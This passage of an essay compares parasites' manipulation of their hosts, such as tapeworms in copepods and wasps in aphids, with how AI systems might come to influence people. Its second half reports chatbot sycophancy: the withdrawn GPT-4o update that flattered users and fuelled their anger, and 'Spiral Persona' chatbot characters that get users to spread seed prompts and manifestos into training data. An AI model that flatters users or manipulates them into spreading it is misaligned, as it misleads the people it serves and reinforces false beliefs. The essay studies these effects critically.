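*Evolutionary nightmare* (Schnydrig, 2019), a news article from the Swiss water research institute Eawag, describes Hafer‐Hahmann's procedure. She kept the worm's whole life cycle going in the laboratory and filmed infected copepods as a disturbance spread through the water. She bred one group of worms from those in very active copepods and another from those in less active ones, fed their offspring to copepods and repeated the process. The difference between the two groups' effects on their hosts grew with each generation. If the differences had come only from the copepods or from chance,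 the offspring of both groups should have had the same effect.

Under the breeder's equation, the change in a single trait over one generation equals its heritability times the difference between the selected parents and the average. Suppose the selected worms' hosts spend 20 percentage points more of their time moving than the average infected copepod, and their offspring's hosts spend 5 points more than that average (invented figures). The heritability is then 5/20, or 0.25. If the worms had no heritable differences, the offspring's hosts would not differ from the average, however strictly the experimenter selected the parents.

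The experiment is good evidence that worm genes influence the copepod's behaviour, so the behaviour can evolve as an extended phenotype. It doesn't show why the behaviour evolved in nature. If worms that take more energy make their copepods more active, selecting for active copepods would also favour those worms, and the behaviour would change as a by-product of the energy they take. A more direct test would use sticklebacks to select the worms. Biologists could breed one line from worms whose copepods were eaten first and another from worms picked at random, then see whether the first line came to affect its hosts more strongly.

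Hafer‐Hahmann also looked for disadvantages of manipulation to the worm, but found no obvious ones that limited the response to selection. An experiment lasting three generations would probably detect only a large disadvantage, though, and a worm in a laboratory dish isn't at risk of being eaten by the wrong predator.

In the companion experiment, Hafer‐Hahmann bred copepods for resistance. She selected on how much each copepod's activity changed between the worm's early stage and its infective stage, to avoid breeding copepods that were simply more or less active, but their ordinary activity shifted anyway. She concluded that copepods may be limited in how fast they can evolve resistance.

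### What 207 studies show together

Experiments like these exist for only a few parasites. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, can test whether hosts in general change when manipulation predicts that they should. The one that Hafer‐Hahmann published in February 2026 contains 1,635 observations, each comparing infected with uninfected hosts. Since the studies measured different things, from swimming speed to hiding, she converted every result into Cohen's *d*:

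*d* = (mean of infected hosts − mean of uninfected hosts) / standard deviation within the groups

She set the sign so that a positive *d* means infected hosts are probably easier for predators to catch.

| Parasites in the host | Observations | Average *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immature | 278 | 0.08 | −0.32 to 0.44 |
| Becoming mature | 75 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.70 |
| Mature | 1,177 | 0.72 | 0.35 to 1.09 |
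| Both immature and mature | 104 | 0.74 | 0.36 to 1.12 |

Given the data and the model's assumptions, each true average has a 95 per cent chance of lying within its interval. A *d* of 0.72 is a medium to large effect. If the measurements follow bell curves, a randomly chosen host with mature parasites is more exposed than a randomly chosen uninfected host about 70 per cent of the time. For immature parasites, the figure is about 52 per cent, barely above chance.

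The result for mature parasites fits the manipulation hypothesis. The result for immature parasites fits less well because, in theory, they should make their hosts harder to catch, which would give a negative *d*. But an average near zero may hide real differences between species. The pairing of host and parasite accounted for 19 per cent of the variation among immature parasites but less than 2 per cent among mature ones. Some immature parasites may therefore protect their hosts, as the tapeworm seems to do in copepods, while others expose them by making them ill.

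Hosts that carried both stages behaved like hosts with only mature parasites. This agrees with the copepod experiments, but we would also expect it if mature parasites take much more energy than immature ones.

### Predators in the tank

The average effect size (*d*) was 0.29 with no predator present (interval −0.08 to 0.66), 0.47 with a dead-end predator (0.04 to 0.87), and 0.63 with the correct next host or a general sign of a predator (0.25 to 0.99). Hafer‐Hahmann found a clear difference between the correct predator and no predator. This suggests that infection does more than change how much an animal moves, since the effect is largest when the host is in danger.

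This evidence for specificity is weak because the figures for the correct predator and the dead-end predator are close, and only 20 studies used a dead-end predator. A loss of fear can also be visible only when there is a threat, whether a parasite's genes, hunger or illness caused it. The same pattern appeared for immature parasites, which die if any predator eats their host.

Direct tests of predation gave results in the same range. For mature parasites the average was 1.04, but the interval was wide, from 0.31 to 1.82, because there were only 65 observations from 32 papers. Hafer-Hahmann concludes that behaviour may often be a reliable stand-in for predation. That may be true on average but fail for a single species, as it did for the killifish with trematodes.

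How hosts became infected may matter too. For mature parasites, *d* was 0.85 in naturally infected hosts and 0.47 in hosts that researchers had infected, although adding this factor did not clearly improve the model. Bold animals may catch more parasites in nature, but this can't explain the whole effect, because the average was still clearly above zero in experimental infections (0.20 to 0.74).

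### Signs of publication bias

Researchers may be less likely to publish a small study that finds nothing than a small study with a striking result. If so, small studies in print will report larger effects than big ones. To look for this, Hafer‐Hahmann used the standard error of *d*, which measures how imprecise a result is. With *n*₁ infected and *n*₂ uninfected animals, it is

SE = √[(*n*₁ + *n*₂)/(*n*₁*n*₂) + *d*²/(2(*n*₁ + *n*₂))]

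For a *d* of 0.72, the standard error is 0.46 with ten animals in each group and 0.15 with a hundred. Without publication bias, *d* should not depend on the standard error, but in the pooled data it rose by 1.45 for each unit of standard error (interval 1.11 to 1.80). At that rate, *d* would be about 0.46 higher in a study with ten animals per group than in one with a hundred.

For immature parasites, by contrast, less precise studies tended to report that infected hosts were harder to catch. In both cases the small studies erred in the direction that theory predicts, as we would expect if researchers or journals preferred results that fit the theory. A preference for dramatic cases could also produce part of this pattern, because researchers need fewer animals to detect a large effect.

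Hafer‐Hahmann included the standard error in all her models to account for the bias. The correction may be incomplete because the software she used reports averages for a study of typical precision by default. If she kept that setting, very large studies should find less than 0.72 for mature parasites.

The new analysis found no decline over the years in the effects reported for mature parasites. Poulin's survey in 2000 had found that reported effects were shrinking, so this is another early worry about the field that looks less serious now.

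### Why the pooled result fits several explanations

Because biologists disagree about how to recognise true manipulation, Hafer‐Hahmann included any change in behaviour or appearance that could plausibly affect the host's risk of being eaten, without trying to exclude side effects. The average of 0.72 therefore measures how much infection exposes hosts to predators, whether through manipulation or side effects.

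The difference between immature and mature parasites doesn't identify the cause either. Mature parasites are usually larger, so side effects should also increase with age. The same problem weakens the timing criterion in single cases. A comparison with parasites of similar size that don't need a predator to eat their host would help. The snail trematodes allow this comparison, but the meta-analysis covered only worms that spread through predation.

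A host's own response could also produce the pattern. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, an infected fish forages more to replace the energy it loses, and its risk of being eaten rises steadily with the parasite's share of its energy. A parasite that is not yet infective gains the most energy over its life by taking a moderate share, because it would lose its host too soon if it took more. An infective parasite that needs a predator to eat the fish does best by taking as much as it can.

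A parasite could therefore make its host bolder at the right moment by taking more energy once it became infective. If selection favoured the increase because bold fish get eaten, this would be manipulation through hunger. If the parasite took more only because it was growing, the boldness would be a by-product. Biologists could look for infective parasites that take more energy than they can use for growth or storage, since transmission would be the only obvious benefit of doing so.

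The model also predicts that a heavily infected fish should grow faster than a healthy one where food is plentiful, and more slowly where it is scarce. Jensen and colleagues point out that infected sticklebacks with unlimited food in a laboratory did grow faster, and their livers held up to 17 per cent more reserves. Studies of infected sticklebacks under natural conditions found reduced growth. These results support the idea that the fish adjusts to the energy it loses, although other differences between laboratories and lakes could contribute.

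### An aphid and two kinds of wasp

In *A Parasitoid of Aphids Manipulates Host Mummification Site*, Reinmann, Vorburger and Hafer-Hahmann (2026) applied all three explanations to one insect. The wasp *Aphelinus chaonia* lays its eggs in black bean aphids. Its larva kills the aphid and pupates inside the empty skin, called a mummy. In the field, mummies seemed to collect in the leaf axils of bean plants, the narrow gaps between leaf and stem, where they might be safer from enemies.

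To find out whether the wasp causes this, the researchers put aphids on 36 bean plants. They added *A. chaonia* to twelve plants, another parasitoid wasp, *Lysiphlebus fabarum*, to twelve more, and no wasps to the rest. *L. fabarum* also kills aphids and turns them into mummies, so a general reaction to a wasp larva should appear with both species. Aphids with *A. chaonia* died in the leaf axils or off the plant far more often than aphids with *L. fabarum*, and more often than healthy aphids were found there. They were rarely on the stem or the undersides of leaves, where the other aphids mostly stayed.

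The researchers then tested whether the mummy's position benefits the wasp. They glued mummies to stems, leaf axils and the upper and lower sides of leaves, so that position no longer depended on the aphid's behaviour. One danger to the wasp is hyperparasitoids, wasps whose larvae feed on other parasitoids. In the laboratory, position made no significant difference to how many mummies they took over. Outdoors, where 72 mummies spent a week in each position, hyperparasitoids emerged from about half of the recovered mummies that hatched, again with no significant difference between positions.

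Mummies on stems disappeared more often outdoors, perhaps because of predators, wind or rain. Fewer wasps survived on stems than on the upper sides of leaves. Survival was also lower on stems than in the leaf axils, a difference that was almost significant. Aphids that carry *A. chaonia* avoid the stem, which may protect the wasp. But they also avoid the undersides of leaves, where wasps survived about as well as in the axils, so the experiment can't explain why the aphids move from the undersides to the axils.

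A side effect is possible, because the two wasps may damage their hosts in different ways. In some aphid species, mummies form where aphids normally moult, so a wasp larva might set off moulting behaviour by accident. Reinmann and colleagues would still find it surprising if one wasp had such a strong side effect and the other had none.

If leaving the colony is a host response, it could not help the aphid itself, which is about to die. It could help the aphid's relatives, since a colony is often a single clone and an aphid that leaves takes the wasp away from its sisters. But *A. chaonia* develops slowly, and the colony may be gone by the time the wasp emerges. Aphids carrying the faster *L. fabarum* should have more reason to leave, yet none did, which also counts against this explanation.

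Manipulation would make sense for a wasp that spends a long time as a defenceless pupa, and in a related system the wasp's genes influence where the aphid dies. Reinmann and colleagues use the word "manipulates" in their title but say they can't give a conclusive answer. They didn't measure how well wasps survive off the plant, where many of the aphids went. If survival is higher there, selection may have favoured wasps that make aphids leave, and the leaf axils may only be where some aphids stop on the way.

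## What plays the part of selection in AI systems

Parasites can manipulate their hosts without intending to. An AI system could come to influence people in a similar way if some process kept the behaviours that influence people and discarded the rest. Whether any process does this depends on how developers build the system.

### How preference training works

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of text. At each point the model predicts the next token, and a training algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably give good answers.

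Preference training adjusts the model further to produce more of the answers that people rate highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers choose prompts, including some that could draw out false or dangerous answers, and have the model answer each one several times. Workers rank the answers by stated norms such as honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. The developers use these rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict how people would rank any answer. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

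A common kind of reward model predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. Equal scores give an even chance, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73 per cent. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the reward model as a proxy for human reviewers. Nobody has to read the answers during the final step, so the answers' effects on people influence the training only to the extent that the earlier rankings reflected them.

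A simple case shows how these updates resemble natural selection. Suppose a model gives either a flattering answer, with probability *p*, or a frank one, and the flattering answer scores higher by *s*. If a single weight *θ* controls the choice, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*θ*), a small update of size *η* raises *p* by about

*η* × *s* × [*p*(1 − *p*)]²

For a gene variant with frequency *p* and a small fitness advantage *s*, the increase per generation is about *s* × *p*(1 − *p*). Under both formulas, the more successful variant spreads until it takes over. Both give zero when *p* is zero, because neither process can strengthen a variant that never occurs. They differ most for rare variants. A gene variant at 1 per cent spreads about 25 times more slowly than one at 50 per cent, while an answer at 1 per cent gains about 640 times more slowly than one at 50 per cent. The algorithms developers use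 in practice change these speeds.

Three processes could give an AI behaviour a selected function, meaning an effect that explains why the behaviour became or stayed common. They are training updates, people's choices among model versions, and the reposting of text that chatbots produce.

| Process | What varies | What lasts | What counts as success | Counterpart of the parasite | Counterpart of the host |
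|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training updates | The model's answers to a prompt | Changes in the weights | A high score from the reward model | A behaviour, or the weights that produce it | The raters, and later the users |
| Choice among versions | Versions of a model | The released version, and whatever developers reuse from it | Use, sales or test results | The version | Its users |
| Reposting | The wording of prompts and other texts | Text online, in users' files and in training data | New copies | The text pattern | Users, and the models that take the pattern up |

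### Do training updates count as selection?

The zebra's stripes are the usual example of a selected function in *The Traditional Selected Effects Theory*. They deterred biting flies and so helped striped zebras outbreed stripeless ones. Several philosophers have extended this account to trained networks. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein describe training as a form of artificial selection, in which a set of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the model's measured error. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that functions can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy, and preference training can give a network first trained to predict text the function of answering questions.

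The traditional account of selection compares rival animals, such as zebras, but a training update adjusts a single model, which has no rivals and leaves no offspring. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection needs neither. If someone spun all 23 letter wheels of a lock at random once a second, hitting a particular phrase would take about 10²⁵ years. If they left each wheel alone once it was right, it would take about ten minutes, although there is only one lock and it never reproduces. For Arthur, cumulative selection requires that a system vary at random, that some of its states last longer than others, and that each state resemble the previous one. Training meets the last two conditions because poor weights change more than good ones and each step is small.

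The condition that variation be random is harder to meet, because the training algorithm calculates which direction will improve the model. Arthur replies that breeders also steer the variation in their animals, and breeding still counts as selection. But a breeder chooses among variants that already exist, whereas the algorithm calculates a change that has not appeared in any variant. Preference training is closer to selection than text prediction is, because the model generates varied answers partly at random before the reward model scores them.

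Critics doubt that training provides the right kind of history. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, argues that current language models face serious and neglected difficulties in meeting the requirement of a selection history. Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote in 2023 that it was "less clear" whether training involved the relevant kind of selection, though they thought learning alone might be enough to give a network functions. In a later summary, they list training alongside evolution and learning as ways a state can be selected.

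The disagreement matters little for explaining why a chatbot behaves as it does. If a chatbot flatters people because flattery raised its scores in training, that effect explains the flattery, just as deterring flies explains a zebra's stripes. The disagreement matters more for predictions that assume a population. For example, Vickery and Poulin's model concerns parasites that share a host and compete to leave descendants. Nothing in a training update corresponds to those competitors, so we can't use the model to predict how strongly a chatbot will influence people.

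A model also gains nothing from a high score. This alone doesn't undermine the comparison, since the fluke larva in the ant's head gains only through its relatives. But a high-scoring answer has no relatives that reproduce. Instead, the training algorithm uses the answer to change the model's weights, which makes similar answers more probable.

### What training rewards, and in whom

Unlike natural selection, developers have purposes, but a behaviour's selected function may differ from what they intended. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when raters reward honesty, the model acquires the function of producing true statements. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes instead that this kind of training directs a model towards human beliefs. The difference matters when raters are wrong. If raters can't check a fact and prefer the answer they already agree with, training strengthens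 agreement. This is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The raters' approval explains this behaviour, even though the developers wanted honesty.

If developers reward a model for keeping people online, they intend the influence, so we can say that the company is manipulating its users in the ordinary sense of the word. The biological comparison is most useful when a behaviour influences people and nobody planned it.

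A high rating also doesn't show that an answer changed anyone. Raters may prefer an answer because it is better, or because its confident tone made them overlook a mistake. Both raise the score, but only the second resembles a parasite's effect on its host. The hosts differ too, since raters judge answers during training and users meet the behaviour later. A behaviour that persuaded raters may have little effect on users, much as Lagrue's parasite improved its transmission through its native host but not through a new one.

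### Choosing among model versions

Companies train several versions of a model, test them and release some. Users then choose among the products, and companies withdraw those that do badly. The AI-assisted essay *The alignment problem is upstream of the model* gives a second-hand account of one release decision at OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI had a version of its GPT-4o model known internally as HH. People who tested it came back more often, and OpenAI released it although its safety team had warned that it was excessively sycophantic. The essay attributes such outcomes to a selection pressure that people designed by choosing the training signals and the measures of success.

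If the account is right, OpenAI chose a sycophantic version, but that choice doesn't show that sycophancy brought the users back. Model versions differ in many ways, and the HH version may also have been friendlier or more useful. In Sober's terms, there was selection of sycophancy, but perhaps not selection for it. To find out whether sycophancy was the cause, OpenAI would have had to compare versions that differed only in how much they flattered people.

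Choosing among finished versions also can't build a complicated behaviour. As Arthur points out, a sieve like the one in Sober's toy produces nothing new. A billion random settings of the letter lock would be expected to match a phrase of only about six letters, and companies compare far fewer versions than that. The process becomes cumulative only when developers build the next version from the successful one, reusing its weights, its training data or the measures that favoured it. Choice among versions can therefore explain why a behaviour is common in the chatbots people use, but training updates explain most of how it arose.

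GPT-4o shows how a model's effect on people can help keep it in use. OpenAI withdrew it on 7 August 2025, and within days users campaigned successfully for its return. *Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez's March 2026 article for CivAI, quotes an OpenAI employee who received many messages asking for the model back, a number of them clearly written by GPT-4o. Users' attachment prolonged the model's use, but that longer use can't explain why they became attached in the first place, because the attachment came before the campaign. It could help explain similar behaviour in later models if their developers kept whatever had made GPT-4o popular.

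### Personas that get users to copy them

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which Lopez published on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, had already described a process in which the text itself spreads. Lopez searched hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and found a pattern that became common in April 2025. A user reports that a chatbot has "awakened". Over a long exchange, the chatbot keeps up a character, which Lopez calls a Spiral Persona, and writes about spirals, recursion and its own consciousness. The user starts posting the persona's text, often in place of posts about earlier interests. Most cases began with GPT-4o, though users could carry the persona over to other companies' models.

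Some of the posts help to produce more personas. Seeds are short prompts that users paste into a chatbot to draw out such a persona, and about half of those that Lopez tried still seemed to work on a newer model, ChatGPT 5. Spores are longer records that define a particular persona, so that a user can restore it in a new conversation or another model. Users also publish manifestos, many of them explicitly meant to enter the training data of future models. Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. In the 2026 article, about 30 per cent of cases had led to a project such as spreading seeds or founding an online community.

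This process resembles the spread of a parasite more than the other two do, because people copy the texts and the texts vary. Lopez documents the copying but does not measure whether the seeds that work better also spread further, which selection would require.

Future models could take up such a pattern without anyone selecting it again. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves that if one continuation is more frequent than others in a set of published texts, a model trained on them to predict the next token will reproduce those frequencies, whatever caused them, provided it can represent them. Suppose a phrase occurs in 2 per cent of chatbot replies, and users repost replies containing it ten times as often as other replies (invented figures). The phrase then appears in 20/(20 + 98), or 17 per cent, of reposted replies, and a model trained only on those would use it at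 the same rate. If reposts made up a tenth of the relevant training text, and the phrase stayed at 2 per cent in the rest, the model would use it 3.5 per cent of the time.

### Douglas's account of the parasite

Lopez treats the persona as the entity that acts and the model as the material it lives in. In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Raymond Douglas argues that the replicator, the thing that gets copied, is the pattern of information that passes between models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom of infection. A persona's apparent kindness is therefore poor evidence that the pattern is harmless. A text that produces friendly, sincere personas may spread because people want to help them, even if spreading it harms those people.

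Douglas borrows a prediction about harm from the study of disease. A parasite that passes between hosts in close contact needs a host that stays active, while one that survives outside the body can damage its host more and still spread. Suppose a user usually talks to a persona for 200 days, and a more harmful variant cuts this to 20 (invented figures). A pattern that lasts only through private conversation loses nine-tenths of its time, but one that spreads through a manifesto the user uploads in the first fortnight spreads just as much. Douglas therefore expects personas that get people to post a great deal to become much more harmful than those with which people have a continuing private relationship. Patterns that spread through training data could do the most damage, since the user only has to upload the text. Where AI systems pass a pattern directly to one another, selection would do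 nothing to limit the harm to people.

Testing this will be difficult because harm makes some cases more visible. Lopez found cases through public posts, so a person harmed by a private persona would rarely have appeared in the sample. Douglas acknowledges that mild cases may be undercounted. A fair comparison would need users recruited whether or not they post.

Douglas also predicted that the patterns would separate into strains, each suited to one way of spreading, and suggested checking in late 2026. If the personas still looked alike then, that would be evidence against strong selection. If single personas used many routes, the parasite comparison would be less useful. Lopez's March 2026 article doesn't sort cases by route. But the typical course Lopez described in 2025 already combined a private relationship, public posting and attempts to reach training data, often in the same user,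 which fits poorly with specialised strains. Douglas allowed that strains might take longer to appear if few people were affected.

### Objections to the parasite account

A reader replying to Douglas thinks that the behaviour comes from training pressure on the model's weights, and that the seeds and spores contribute little. Mystical talk pleases some users, so a model trained for approval learns to steer suitable conversations towards it. The reader's main evidence is that new cases stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone. About half of the accounts that Lopez was following also stopped posting such material after August 2025. This is good evidence that most cases depended on that model, but weaker evidence against a spreading pattern, since a parasite also declines when it loses its best host, and about half of the accounts continued.

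Similar personas may not come from the same copied text, either. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a pseudonymous reply, points out that chatbots could produce the same themes because their training data overlap heavily. Biologists face the same problem with the crickets and earwigs that seek water. The reply proposes training two models that differ only in whether their data include text about Spiral Personas. If both produced such personas, that text would not be necessary to produce them.

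Another reader objected that AI systems don't evolve by natural selection, because companies copy the weights without errors and nothing in the process resembles reproduction with inherited variation. This is a strong objection to treating the model as the parasite, but it doesn't apply to Douglas's version, in which the parasite is text that people copy and alter.

Another objection is that an AI system could design a persuasive message directly, by predicting how people will react, while parasites have to wait for useful mutations. Douglas replies that much of human culture developed without such foresight. For example, people kept ways of preparing food that worked, without knowing why they worked. Selection among many half-random variants might likewise find patterns that no single system could work out, though Douglas is very unsure of this. If design produces most of the persuasive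 patterns, studying an AI system's reasoning will predict the next one better than parasitology will.

### What the biological concept leaves out

Suppose developers train an AI tutor with a reward whenever a pupil returns the next day. The tutor starts to offer harder exercises just as the pupil's interest fades, the pupil returns more often, and training strengthens the tutor's habit. In the terms used for parasites, this is selected manipulation, because the tutor changes the pupil's behaviour and does so because that effect was rewarded in training. Yet if the pupil learns well, knows how the tutor works and is glad of it, few people would call it manipulation in the ordinary sense, which implies wrongdoing. That accusation needs further evidence, usually of harm, concealment or influence that bypasses people's judgement.

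By Lopez's definition, a persona is parasitic only if it harms the user as well as perpetuating itself. Lopez thinks most Spiral Personas qualify, mainly because they reinforce false beliefs, but also reports cases that seem harmless and effects ranging from preventing suicide to causing it. One reader objected that a claim about "most cases" needed data. Biologists who require harm, as Heil does, mean a loss of fitness. That is the wrong measure for people, because a chatbot that leaves someone deluded and in debt has harmed them even if they have just as many children.

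*RLHF-Trained LLMs are Parasitic by Design*, a short concept note, goes further and calls preference-trained models parasitic because training favours approval over an understanding of the world. But people often approve of answers that help them, so training for approval isn't proof that users lose anything. A researcher would have to measure whether they do, for instance by comparing the decisions of people who used the model with those of similar people who didn't.

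An ant has no beliefs about the fluke, so most of the biology has no counterpart to concealment. People can ask how an AI system works, and it matters whether the answer is true. If the pupil would stop using the tutor after learning how it chooses exercises, the tutor's influence depends on the pupil not knowing. Even then, the developers might not have hidden anything on purpose, so the evidence should cover both what users understand and what the company told them.

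Judgement is harder to test. A reader of Lopez's post questioned the word "parasitic" because the users seemed to be acting voluntarily, out of sympathy for a being they thought was conscious, whereas a parasite's host has no choice. Lopez answered that consent has no bearing on whether the personas behave as parasites. That is right for the biological concept, which doesn't depend on consent. For the ordinary concept, consent matters a great deal, but so does how a person came to give it. Someone who helps a persona after weighing good evidence differs from someone who helps it because the chatbot spent weeks praising them as specially chosen.

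*Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI*, another forum post, compares people under the influence of AI to zombie ants and would call any system "parasitic" if it uses people merely as a means to its goals. This definition adds a moral idea that is absent from the ant case, since we don't think a fungus owes an ant respect. It would also cover influence with no history of selection. For example, a chatbot that tricked a user into sending money, in a way that no earlier version had tried and no training had rewarded, would have cheated the user but would not be a selected manipulator in the parasitologists' sense.

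## Chatbot behaviours judged by the parasitologists' criteria

Poulin's four criteria need some adjustment to apply to chatbots. Instead of a gain in fitness, a behaviour must bring a higher score in training, or more use or sales for the company. It fits a purpose if it appears when it brings that gain, and with the people who provide it. These two criteria work much as they do for parasites.

Complexity is weaker evidence of selected manipulation in a chatbot than in a worm. Illness rarely produces several changes that all help a bird find an ant, so a complicated change in an infected ant needs a special explanation. A language model has already learned from novels, love letters and sales patter, so it can produce an elaborate guilt trip without being rewarded for it. Convergence is also weaker evidence, because chatbots' training data overlap and often include one another's answers. Flattery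 in five chatbots may therefore have a single origin, like the pink colour that related trematodes cause in coral polyps.

Experiments can make up for this, because developers can rerun a model's training, while biologists can't rerun a worm's evolution. Four comparisons would help most:

- Test the same model before and after the training in question. If the behaviour was already at full strength, that training did not produce it.
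- Train two copies, one with the usual reward and one with a reward that ignores the influence on the user. If the behaviour rises equally in both, it is a correlated response to something else that the reward favours.
- Train several copies with different amounts of the reward. A behaviour that the reward strengthens should rise with the amount, although a correlated response would do the same.
- Include users on whom the tactic does not pay. If training rewards the influence itself, the model should learn to leave them alone, provided it can recognise them.

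### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes its changes together weakened the main signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

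An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points lower on user ratings. If the ratings get 20 per cent of the weight and the main signal gets the rest, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 points. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Two changes that each shift 20 per cent of the weight to user ratings would therefore put the flattering answer ahead only when combined. This fits OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

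OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but no controlled test supports it. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not separate the effects. Its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The few users who tried the update before its release liked it, and OpenAI went ahead on that evidence, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. According to the second-hand account of the release, the safety team had warned about excessive sycophancy, but OpenAI says its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged it. Either way, the users' approval benefited this version of the model, even if flattery was not the reason for it.

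The live experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, is a better test because it varied the flattery itself. Participants discussed a personal conflict with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Sycophancy raised the rated quality of the answers by 0.38 points and the stated likelihood of using the model again by 0.51 points, with standard errors of 0.09 and 0.13. It also made participants more confident that they were right (by 1.06 points) and less willing to repair the conflict (by 0.51).

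Flattery therefore made users more certain and earned their approval in the same conversation. But the certainty may not have caused the approval. People may simply enjoy an agreeable answer and become more certain as a side effect. Testing a model that praised participants' writing but stayed neutral about the conflict would help to separate these explanations. The experiment also recorded what people said they would do, not whether they came back.

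### Where sycophancy comes from

Preference training can strengthen flattery only if the reward favours flattery or something that goes with it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put this condition in an equation. For a prompt in which the user holds a false belief,

change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(*A*, *w*) / mean of *w*

where *A* is 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects them. The weight *w* is e^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the training. The covariance and the mean both refer to the answers the model gave before this training. Biologists use the same formula, a simple case of the Price equation, with fitness in place of *w*.

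Suppose a model agrees with the user in 20 per cent of its answers, and an agreeing answer gets on average twice the weight of a correction. The share of agreeing answers rises to 0.4/1.2, or 33 per cent. If the model had agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the share would rise to about 2 per cent. The covariance is positive whether raters like the agreement itself or a warm tone that tends to come with it, so the formula doesn't explain why agreeing answers score well.

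Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts, to find out how often the models favour agreement. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others, as we would expect if sycophancy depends on what the reward favours. But the researchers were choosing among finished answers, so the experiment doesn't show where the flattery in those answers came from.

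To trace it, researchers need versions of a model from each stage of its training, which only a few developers release. Between learning to predict text and preference training, a model usually goes through a supervised stage, in which it learns to imitate sample answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after every stage. The table shows how often each model was sycophantic just before and just after preference training (in per cent).

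| Model | Drops a correct answer when the user objects | Agrees with the user's opinions | Affirms the user when giving advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 53.4 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 | 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 50.9 → 45.1 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Yang and colleagues suspect it came from the sample answers, since the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them as preference examples. But commercial models that had been through preference training wrote a sizeable share of those answers. The open models may therefore have picked up sycophancy that preference training produced in the commercial models, much as a parasite can inherit a trait that selection favoured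 in its ancestors.

Studies disagree partly because "sycophancy" covers different behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions. When someone in the prompt suggested a wrong answer, even base models, which have only learned to predict text, shifted towards it. They shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. This shift may not be flattery, since a professor's opinion is usually good evidence.

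The results were different when the researchers tested whether models give way in conversation. They let a model answer correctly and then objected without giving a reason. Base models mostly kept their answers, whereas the finished models dropped more than half of those they held least firmly. The change was already present after the supervised stage. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in the OLMo 2 family. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, also found that base models generally give way much less to misleading cues. But comparing base models with finished ones can't show which later stage is responsible.

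The clearest AI example of a correlated response comes from OLMo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues reported that preference training made this model drop correct answers under pressure 32 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. They used short challenges, such as asking whether the model was sure, on questions that every model in the study could answer. In November Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points in the same model, but their objections escalated to citing sources, and the model already gave way 60 per cent of the time before preference training.

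The preference data did not openly reward giving way to users. The preferred answers agreed with the user about as often as the rejected ones (5.9 and 6.4 per cent). When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6 per cent of the time. But for about half the pairs, as a shortcut, OLMo 3's developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write the preferred answers and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, write the rejected ones. The large model gave way to users 22.5 times as often as the small one, so as OLMo 3 learned to write more like the large model, it also became more likely to give way.

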